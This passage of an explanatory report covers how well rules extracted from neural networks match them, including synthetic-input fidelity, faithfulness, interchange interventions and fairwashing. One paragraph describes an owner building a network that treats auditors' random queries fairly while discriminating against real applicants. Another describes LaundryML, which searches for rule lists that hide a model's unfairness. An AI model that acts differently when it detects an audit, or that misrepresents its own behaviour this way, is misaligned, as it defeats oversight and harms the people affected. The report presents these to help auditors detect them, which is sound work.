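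3. They train the I-Net, itself a feedforward network, to take these weights as input and output the numbers that describe a tree. For each branching test, some of these numbers select a feature and others give a threshold for every feature, of which the tree uses the one for the selected feature. Each leaf gets a probability for one of the classes.
4. During training, they compare each tree's probabilities with the classes from the corresponding network, using the artificial data on which that network was trained, and adjust the I-Net to reduce the mismatch.

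The last step explains how the I-Net can do better than blind queries. The trainers know where each artificial network's data lay, and they reward the I-Net for matching the network there. The I-Net can therefore learn to infer from a network's weights where its data probably lay. Because the I-Net takes the weights as a list of fixed length, a network with a different number of weights needs a different I-Net.

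In a demonstration with two features, most of the data lay in one corner. The I-Net's tree had a fidelity of 99.8 per cent, while the best tree from synthetic queries reached 36.2 per cent because it reproduced a large region that held almost no data and missed the corner. This test favoured the I-Net, since the data came from the same kind of generator as its training data.

The I-Net had the highest average fidelity on six of the eight real datasets. All three kinds of synthetic queries beat it on the other two, medical insurance and heart disease. Its lead was smaller for soft decision trees, which test a weighted sum of all the features at each branch and are harder to read. For these, the I-Net averaged 92.1 per cent and uniform queries 82.8. Marton and colleagues suggest that a more complex surrogate can copy the network's behaviour in both the relevant and the irrelevant regions, while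 a small tree cannot copy both well.

The I-Net still depends on a guess about the real distribution, though the guess now affects its training rather than the queries. An earlier version, trained on data from a single type of distribution, averaged only 50.7 per cent for ordinary trees on the same eight datasets. A network whose data looked unlike any of the artificial datasets could still get a poor tree.

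A user without data could not tell whether this had happened. All the figures in the table, including the average of 86.2 per cent, come from real test data. Someone with only a network and an I-Net would get a tree but no fidelity figure, and the I-Net's results on the eight datasets range from 73 to 100 per cent. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that without the training data nobody can calculate a representative fidelity or identify a misleading tree.

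### What NeuroRule's accuracy figures measure

Kodavanti and colleagues are more optimistic. They evolved rule sets on as many synthetic inputs as there were original ones, drawn uniformly from the original feature ranges. They conclude that extraction is viable without the original data, though performance is slightly lower.

They trained each network on the middle 80, 90 or 95 per cent of a dataset and set aside the cases with extreme values. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over ten runs on held-out cases from the middle part.

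| Dataset | Middle part | Network | Rules from original inputs | Rules from synthetic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 80% | 100.0 | 94.7 | 92.7 |
| Breast cancer | 90% | 97.9 | 93.8 | 88.3 |
| Breast cancer | 95% | 92.5 | 89.9 | 82.4 |
| Heart disease | 80% | 88.8 | 90.0 | 83.5 |
| Heart disease | 90% | 88.0 | 87.6 | 83.3 |
| Heart disease | 95% | 90.2 | 88.6 | 84.9 |
| Diabetes | 80% | 74.9 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
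| Diabetes | 90% | 72.6 | 71.2 | 70.5 |
| Diabetes | 95% | 72.6 | 72.1 | 71.1 |

Synthetic inputs lowered accuracy in all nine cases, by an average of 3.8 points. The largest drop, from 89.9 to 82.4 per cent, was on the breast cancer data with the 95 per cent split. On the extreme cases that the networks had not seen in training, the average drop was only 2.3 points, perhaps because uniform sampling covers extreme values well.

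The program maximises agreement with the network, which Kodavanti and colleagues call "accuracy", but these figures must measure agreement with the true labels, not fidelity. The network itself scores 92.5 per cent in the third row, and it would score 100 per cent if it were being compared with itself.

In the third row, the bounds linking accuracy and fidelity allow a fidelity of 74.9 to 89.9 per cent for the rules from synthetic inputs and 82.4 to 97.4 per cent for the rules from original inputs. These ranges overlap, so the drop in accuracy does not prove that fidelity fell.

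The first row is an exception. The network classifies every held-out case correctly, so the rules' accuracy on those cases is also their fidelity. Fidelity was 94.7 per cent with original inputs and 92.7 per cent with synthetic ones, a loss of only 2 points.

That result is hard to reconcile with the 37.9 per cent that Marton and colleagues found for uniform queries on the same diagnostic breast cancer data. The two generators are essentially the same when features are scaled to between 0 and 1. But the networks and extraction methods differed, and Kodavanti and colleagues tested on cases without extreme values. The generator and the dataset are evidently not enough to predict how well fidelity will carry over.

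Kodavanti and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to regions where the network had little training data and its decision boundary is inaccurate. Uniform sampling gives these regions more weight, so the rules copy more of the network's errors there. This leaves a short rule set with fewer conditions for the regions where most patients are. The conditions used for sparse regions may still be useful to someone who wants to know how the network behaves there.

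### Which inputs should count?

Marton and colleagues argue that rules should match the network especially where many real inputs lie, and that the network's behaviour on inputs that never occur matters less. Researchers who study feature attributions, which score how much each feature contributed to one output, have made similar arguments. They often call the region where real data lie the "data manifold".

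Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose the principle that an explanation's score should not change when the model's behaviour off the data manifold changes. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) supports this with an artificial task in which the correct explanation is known. A method that queries the model off the manifold got a quarter of the explanations wrong with minimal noise in the data, and two thirds wrong with more noise. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a model's behaviour on inputs off the manifold is extrapolation, because training did not determine it.

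A network's owner could also deliberately deceive an auditor. If the owner expected the auditor to send uniform random inputs, they could build a network that detected unrealistic inputs and treated them fairly, while discriminating against real applicants. Rules extracted from the auditor's queries would describe the fair behaviour, and their fidelity on further uniform draws could be close to 100 per cent.

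Correlated features are the first reason to count other inputs. On the farm where all red tomatoes are big and all yellow ones small, "big means ripe" matches the tomato network every time. On the farm where red tomatoes are small and yellow ones big, it matches only half the time, because the network never classifies a big yellow tomato as ripe. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) use a similar example in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* to argue that high fidelity on the original distribution is not enough. They point out that many of the faults people hope to find by reading rules appear only when the distribution changes, for instance when a hospital adopts a model from another hospital.

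They tested this with records of defendants from two states, students from two school districts and patients from two counties. In each case, they extracted explanations using one group and measured fidelity on the other. MUSE, an existing method, produces rule sets that match the network on the original data. Their own method, ROPE, looks for explanations that also match when a few features of each input change slightly. For rule sets, it tries several such changes to each input and counts a rule as wrong if any of them leads the network to a different class. The table gives fidelity in per cent for a five-layer network, first on the original group and then on the other.

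| Records | MUSE | ROPE, one rule set | ROPE, several rule sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants on bail | 75 → 59 | 64 → 61 | 82 → 77 |
| Students | 66 → 51 | 65 → 63 | 73 → 71 |
| Patients | 79 → 61 | 73 → 69 | 84 → 78 |

MUSE lost 15 to 18 points of fidelity and ROPE lost 2 to 6. Part of each loss may be overfitting, since the initial fidelity was measured on the data from which the method extracted the rules. Still, real data from one place can be a poor guide to fidelity in another. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate similarly lost more than half its fidelity on the lowest incomes.

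Hostile inputs are a harder case because an attacker chooses them. If the rules and the network disagree on even one input that the attacker can submit, the attacker can submit it every time, and fidelity on those submissions is zero, however rare the input was in past data. Relying on the rules against an attacker therefore requires a proof that they agree with the network on every input the attacker could choose.

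Both sides can agree to leave out impossible inputs, such as a tomato that is both red and yellow. Some methods produce explanations that logically guarantee a classifier's output. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reports the objection that these methods consider every point in the feature space, realistic or not, and describes inferring constraints on the inputs as a remedy. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring constraints between features can also produce very many redundant explanations.

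The dispute is about inputs that are possible but rare, and whether they matter depends on how the rules will be used. If they are meant to summarise how a bank's network treated last year's applicants, only the distribution of those applicants matters, so a mismatch on a type of client who never applied is harmless. But someone who wants to establish that sex never affects a decision has to consider every possible applicant.

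Someone without real data can't evaluate on the real distribution, however convincing the arguments for doing so. Restricting synthetic inputs to the manifold requires a model of the manifold, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that someone must then check that model too. Checking it normally takes real data. A fidelity figure obtained without such data describes agreement on the generator's inputs and should be labelled that way.

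### What to report when there are no real inputs

Before turning to synthetic inputs, it is worth checking whether real ones are available. A bank that cannot release its clients' records could run the rule model and the network on them itself and release only the fidelity and the number of clients covered by each rule. The problem with the credit-card tree would have been obvious from these numbers. If the old data no longer exist but the network is still in use, fidelity can be measured on its new inputs, since this requires no true labels.

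Failing that, the report should describe the generator in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test: each feature's range and distribution, any correlations, the combinations excluded, and the source of this information. A reader can't evaluate "fidelity 95 per cent" without details such as "on 20,000 uniform draws within the published ranges".

Someone who can't tell which of several synthetic distributions is most realistic should score the rules on all of them and report the lowest score most prominently. The distributions should include plausible extremes, such as a crop with many small red tomatoes, and should vary the correlations between features. If the real distribution is a blend of the ones tested, fidelity on real inputs cannot be below the lowest score, apart from sampling error. Otherwise it could be lower, but a wide spread between the scores is still a reason for caution.

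Fidelity for each class shows whether a rule model has just learned to repeat the most common one. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that copy graph networks, reports how often this happened with one attack that trains its copy without real data. In ten runs with 687 queries each, three copies gave every input the same class, and average fidelity was 47.2 per cent. With 13,752 queries, six copies did so, and the average was 44.1 per cent. Studies that extract rules from synthetic inputs should therefore repeat the extraction several times and report the spread of results alongside the average.

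If the network's inputs include sex, race or age group, the generator can fix each value in turn and draw the other features at random, so that fidelity can be compared between groups. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) summarises such comparisons by the largest deviation of any group's fidelity from the average and by the average difference between groups. Real groups also differ in their other features, and the generator should reflect those differences if they are known. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* found gaps in fidelity of up to 13.5 per cent between groups on real data for surrogates that cover the whole domain, including small decision trees.

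Each rule's fidelity should be reported with the share of synthetic inputs that the rule covers. People who know the field can often judge whether these shares are realistic without seeing the data. A loan officer would know that hardly any client makes a payment of 373,000, and would distrust a tree that used this amount in its first test.

The same person can judge examples of disagreement, so the report should list some from each rule, together with both models' classes. An example that could never occur reveals a fault in the generator, and an ordinary one reveals a fault in the rules. For "red means ripe", the whole report fits in a small table:

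| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Generator | Random draws from the six valid kinds of tomato |
| Fidelity, all kinds equally common | 83% |
| Fidelity, 1% small red tomatoes | 99% |
| Fidelity, 40% small red tomatoes (lowest) | 60% |
| Fidelity by network's class, equal crop | Ripe 100%, not ripe 75% |
| Fidelity by rule, equal crop | Red 67%, yellow 100% |
| Disagreement | Small red tomato: network "not ripe", rule "ripe" |

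A grower who reads the last line can work out the fidelity on the farm from just the number of small red tomatoes it produces.

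## Does high fidelity show how the network reaches its answers?

High fidelity shows which classes a network gives, but not how it arrives at them. Two sets of rules can match a network on every real input and still explain its answers by different features. Even a perfect match on the whole input domain doesn't show how the network computes its answers, because different calculations can produce the same results.

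### Fidelity and faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how a model reaches its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

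According to Jacovi and Goldberg, researchers who treat fidelity as evidence of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Models that work in the same way do give the same outputs, so any mismatch proves that the rules do not describe what the network did with that input. But models that work differently can also give the same outputs. For example, a pocket calculator finds 7 × 8 by computing it, while a printed multiplication table gives the same answer without any calculation.

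Many researchers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" interchangeably, so the two are easy to confuse. For example, Dembinsky and colleagues use "Output Faithfulness" for the agreement between a surrogate's outputs and the original model's, which this report calls fidelity.

### The case for comparing outputs

Anyone who can query a network can measure fidelity, without human judgement or labels. There is no list of the network's true reasons to check an explanation against. Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not help because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also advise against using true labels, since an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

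White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, argue that a satisfactory explanation cannot be separated from a measure of its fidelity. Their system, CLEAR, finds the smallest changes to an input that change the model's predicted class, then checks how well a local surrogate predicts where the class changes. A surrogate that passes this check matches the model's behavior beyond the original input.

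Queries alone can also reveal serious faults. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a stroke trial and made 24 flawed copies. In some copies, the predicted risk was too low for one group of patients. In others, it jumped at an arbitrary age or blood pressure, or the effect of a known risk factor was reversed. The language model GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times using only queries and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the copy with the smallest reversed effect.

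Access to the weights added little. For the two unaltered neural networks, GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had an average R-squared of 0.947 with queries alone and 0.951 with the weights. However, Liu and Yang planted every flaw by altering the model's output, where queries can detect it. The experiment supports using queries to find faults in behaviour, but it could not test whether queries reveal how a network works inside.

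### When features go together

The tomato network classifies a tomato as ripe only if it is both red and not small. Suppose a farm grows only three of the six kinds of tomato: medium red, big red and small yellow. The rules "red means ripe" and "not small means ripe" both match the network on every tomato the farm grows. The first rule suggests that the network looks only at colour, and the second suggests that it looks only at size. Fidelity on the farm's tomatoes gives no reason to prefer either rule.

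| Tomato | Grows on the farm | Network | "Red means ripe" | "Not small means ripe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, medium or big | yes | ripe | ripe | ripe |
| yellow, small | yes | not ripe | not ripe | not ripe |
| red, small | no | not ripe | **ripe** | not ripe |
| yellow, medium or big | no | not ripe | not ripe | **ripe** |

Changing one feature at a time shows that both rules disagree with the network. If we make a big red tomato small, the network's class changes to "not ripe", but "red means ripe" still gives "ripe". If we make it yellow instead, "not small means ripe" fails in the same way. Each check takes one query, but it uses a tomato that the farm never grows, so the farm's test data would not include it.

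Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can have high fidelity without using the same features as the model. Their example has two numerical features that are always equal. If the model uses only one and the explanation uses only the other, the explanation's fidelity is 100 per cent. If the model's feature is one it should not use, such as race, the explanation does not reveal this.

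Perfectly matched features are rare, but the same problem can arise when models agree on most inputs. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked whether researchers can learn about a closed language model by studying an open one. They compared eleven models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini. The study included no extracted rules, and none of the models was trained to imitate another, so the results apply to rule extraction only by analogy.

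The main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 prompts, Chlenski and colleagues recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other. They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much that preference changed. The table shows the median squared correlation (r²) between pairs of models. An r² of 1 would mean that one model's values perfectly predict the other's.

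| Prompts | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on the effect of removing a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The results do not show that models always agree more on answers than on the evidence for them. In the first row the models appear to do so, but much of the 0.718 comes from their agreeing on which questions are true and which are false. Among questions with the same correct answer, the gap mostly disappears, and where both models are right, it reverses.

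The results show that agreement on predictions cannot substitute for agreement on the effects of removing text. When the researchers removed sentences, the median agreement on the effects was 0.451. Repeated measurements suggested that it could have reached at least 0.913, so random noise does not explain the low median. When they removed single words instead, the median fell to 0.168, while agreement on predictions stayed at about 0.72.

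### Explanations that mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether people would trust a biased model after seeing a high-fidelity explanation of it. They used records of about 32,000 defendants and asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to decide who is too risky to release on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

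Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the features the students wanted. The model was itself a set of rules, so they could show some participants exactly how it worked. Others saw one of three explanations extracted from it. Each of the 41 students who took part said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
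|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 9 and 88 per cent is too large to be due to chance. The three explanations had similar fidelity, and the difference came from whether they mentioned race and gender. The researchers had told the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the students evidently still read the rules as the model's reasons.

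A company could also hide unequal outcomes. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, coined the title's term for making an unfair model look fair. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in how often people received the favourable class. Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that minimise:

(1 − β) · disagreement with the model + β · unfairness of the rules + λ · number of rules

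With β at 0, the program does ordinary rule extraction. Raising β produces rules that look fairer but match the model less often. The models in the main experiments were groups of decision trees, though the program also worked on a neural network. For each dataset, the researchers took hundreds of rule lists, kept those with at most half the model's unfairness, and picked the one with the highest fidelity. They also used an auditing tool to rank features by their influence on the model and on the rules.

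| Dataset | Groups compared | Fidelity | Unfairness, model | Unfairness, rules | Influence rank of gender or race, model → rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | men and women | 90.8% | 0.13 | 0.058 | 2nd → last |
| Reoffending | by race | 74.8% | 0.17 | 0.080 | 5th → 13th |

A fidelity of 74.8 per cent should not convince any auditor, but fairwashing can require a smaller loss. Suppose the share of men who receive the favourable class is 13 percentage points higher than the share of women. The rules can hide the whole gap by giving the favourable class to a further 13 per cent of the women. If a third of the people are women, that is 4.3 per cent of everyone, and fidelity can be as high as 95.7 per cent. If the disadvantaged group is 5 per cent of the population, fidelity can exceed 99 per cent.

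This kind of deception is impossible when fidelity is 100 per cent on the people concerned, because unfairness in this sense depends only on the model's outputs. Even then, it is possible to hide which feature a model uses, as in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof.

Later work made fairwashing look harder to catch. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment on four datasets, with neural networks among the models. Surrogates with at most half the model's unfairness had fidelity above 81 per cent on the reoffending data and above 90 per cent on the other three datasets. The credit models had little unfairness to hide, with a gap of about 0.03 between men and women. Fidelity was similar for people whose records had not been used to build the surrogate, so checking for a drop in fidelity on new cases would not expose the deception.

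Comparing fidelity between groups is a better check, because the mismatches that hide a gap must occur in at least one group. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that large differences can suggest fairwashing, but that any imperfect surrogate will show some difference. An auditor should also choose the inputs. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) tested whether a company could tamper with the data it gives an auditor without being detected. On one dataset, tampering escaped detection when the sample contained 10 per cent of the original records but not when it contained 20 per cent.

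A surrogate can misrepresent fairness without anyone intending it. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a surrogate language model learned to imitate one that detects hateful text. The two models' scores agreed closely after a few hundred queries, but the surrogate needed roughly 500 to 750 queries to reproduce the original's performance gap between groups.

One remedy for misleading explanations is to let people ask their own questions. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six more students a tool that could show, for example, how the bail model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Six is a tiny sample, but the approach makes sense because it stops whoever writes an explanation from choosing which features people see.

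More information about a model can lead people to follow it more often without helping them understand it. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts failure for every Black man and a pass for everyone else. Some participants saw only basic information and the model's predictions, while others also saw accurate but irrelevant charts and statistics. Those who saw the most information followed the model in 82.6 per cent of cases, compared with 69.5 per cent for the rest, and no participant worked out the rule.

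A rule can also have high fidelity to this model without showing that the model discriminates. The model is 93.7 per cent accurate, and predicting a pass for everyone would be 94.8 per cent accurate, so Black men made up at most 11.5 per cent of the candidates. The rule "everyone passes" therefore has a fidelity of at least 88.5 per cent to the model, even though the model decides by race and gender alone.

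### What agreement on the whole domain settles

If a rule model matches the network on every valid input, it also shows correctly how changing one valid input to another affects the network's answer. Correlated features can then no longer hide the effects of such changes, but the wording of the rules can still mislead. For example, two decision trees match the tomato network on all six kinds of tomato, but one tests colour first and the other tests size first. For a small yellow tomato, the colour-first tree stops at "yellow, so not ripe" and the size-first tree stops at "small, so not ripe". Each tree gives only one reason for the rejection, but either fault is enough, so correcting just one would not change the network's class to "ripe".

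Exact agreement also doesn't show what the network uses a feature for. Suppose a rule list that exactly matches a bank's network proves that changing an applicant's recorded race never changes the decision. The network could still estimate race from the applicant's postcode and act on the estimate. The rules would show how the postcode affects decisions, but not that the network uses it to estimate race.

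The steps inside the network remain open too. The original tomato network has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and its output is σ(h₁ + h₂ − 1). Here is a different network for the same task:

k₁ = ReLU(yellow + small)

k₂ = ReLU(yellow + small − 1)

output = σ(1 − 2k₁ + 2k₂)

| Tomato | h₁ | h₂ | k₁ | k₂ | Sum inside σ, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, medium or big | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
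| red, small | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| yellow, medium or big | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| yellow, small | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The two networks give every tomato the same class and probability, so any rule model has the same fidelity to both. But they work in opposite ways. The original's hidden units are active only for ripe tomatoes. In the new network, k₁ counts a tomato's faults, and k₂ corrects the total when there are two. If an engineer forced all the hidden units to output zero, the original network would classify every tomato as "not ripe" and the new one would classify every tomato as "ripe".

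### Comparing the steps inside

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes this limitation in terms of causal models, which consist of variables and a mechanism that determines each variable from the others. A causal model of a network's behaviour needs only two variables, an input and the output it causes, and fidelity compares the rules and the network at this level. The comparison gives some causal information, because changing a network's input is a way of intervening on it. But a surrogate that matches only the behaviour, as LIME's does, "lacks any connection to the internal causal dynamics" of the original model.

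Comparing the steps requires at least one more variable between input and output. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious method is to check the first pair, check the second pair and then compare the two results. To test whether a network works this way, we can use an interchange intervention:

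1. Give the network the shapes triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "false".
2. Give it a second input whose first pair does not match, and record the values of the hidden units that supposedly hold the result for the first pair.
3. Run the first input again, but replace those units' values with the recorded ones.
4. Check whether the answer changes to "true", as it should if the units now indicate that neither pair matches.

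Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps for which the network and the proposed method give the same answer. If the recorded values always come from the input the network is already processing, the swaps change nothing, and this accuracy equals fidelity.

The colour-first tree for tomatoes fails this test. If some hidden units hold the result of the colour test, copying their values from a small red tomato into a run on a big yellow one should produce "ripe", the class for a big red tomato. But in the original network, h₁ and h₂ are both 0 for both tomatoes, so copying them changes nothing and the class stays "not ripe". The size-first tree fails for the same reason. Both trees have a fidelity of 100 per cent, but neither shows that the hidden layer detects "red and not small" in a single step.

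Weight-based extraction can have this problem too, even though it starts from the network's own units. The formulas that NN2Rules finds for h₁ and h₂ describe those units, but its final list contains only colour and size. The method produces the same list for the network with k₁ and k₂, so the final rules don't show which network they came from.

Weight-based rules can be more faithful than black-box rules, but only if they keep the intermediate steps. EC-DT keeps them by testing hidden units directly, but the resulting conditions are hard to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar approach from the 1990s for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Researchers grouped the network's hidden values into a few states and described its decisions as moves between them, so each state in the extracted model corresponded to a group of those values.

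A person can also have a network's weights without understanding them. Geiger and colleagues note that looking at the weights of a network trained on the shapes task does not show whether it checks the pairs separately. In earlier work, Geiger and others had to search for a new set of axes for the hidden values before they could match the method's steps to the network. The result for one pair was spread across many units.

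### Testing a claim of faithfulness

A claim that rules reflect the network's process needs tests that could prove it wrong. The right test depends on the claim:

| Claim | Test | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| These conditions are enough for this class | Keep them true and vary every other feature | Queries |
| This input got its class because of this condition | Make the condition false and keep everything else the same | Queries |
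| The network needs this hidden unit for this class | Replace the unit's output with zero or its average | Internal values |
| These hidden units carry out this step of the rules | Copy their values from a run on another input | Internal values |

"Yellow means not ripe" passes the test in the first row and "red means ripe" fails it. Results in the second row need more care. Changing a small yellow tomato to red leaves it "not ripe" because the network also rejects it for its size, so the result doesn't show that colour is irrelevant. Changing features together as well as one at a time would reveal that either colour or size is enough for rejection.

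One hidden unit can make up for the loss of another in the same way. Setting h₁ alone to zero for a big red tomato lowers the sum inside σ from 1 to 0 and the output to exactly 0.5, which still counts as "ripe". Someone who switched off one unit at a time would conclude that neither is needed, although switching off both changes the class.

With real data, changing one feature can create an unrealistic input, so testers should prefer changes that could really happen and report results for unusual inputs separately.

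Similar internal measurements are weak evidence that models reach their answers in the same way, unless someone also intervenes on the models or their inputs. In the study by Chlenski and colleagues, the attention given to each sentence correlated closely across open language models, with a median r² of 0.904. But one model's attention to a sentence barely predicted how much removing that sentence would change another model's answer, with a median r² of 0.002.

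Even passing the internal tests does not prove that an explanation is the only correct one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exactly one of two inputs is on". A network could, for example, do this by checking that at least one input is on and that they are not both on, or by checking for each of the two valid combinations. Two candidate methods each achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy in several different places in the same network.

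Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop asking for a unique explanation and require only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour and allow people to change it. Another option is to add stricter criteria. A different line of work avoids choosing an explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is.

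Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any readable explanation of a complex model can be completely faithful, since simplifying the process means leaving something out. They recommend measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks or parts of the input domain. For extracted rules, this could mean reporting how often each rule passes each kind of test, alongside its fidelity. A bank that uses rules to tell rejected applicants what to change needs them to do well in the tests on inputs, especially for applicants close to approval. An engineer who plans to repair the network by editing its weights also needs the rules to do well in the internal tests.
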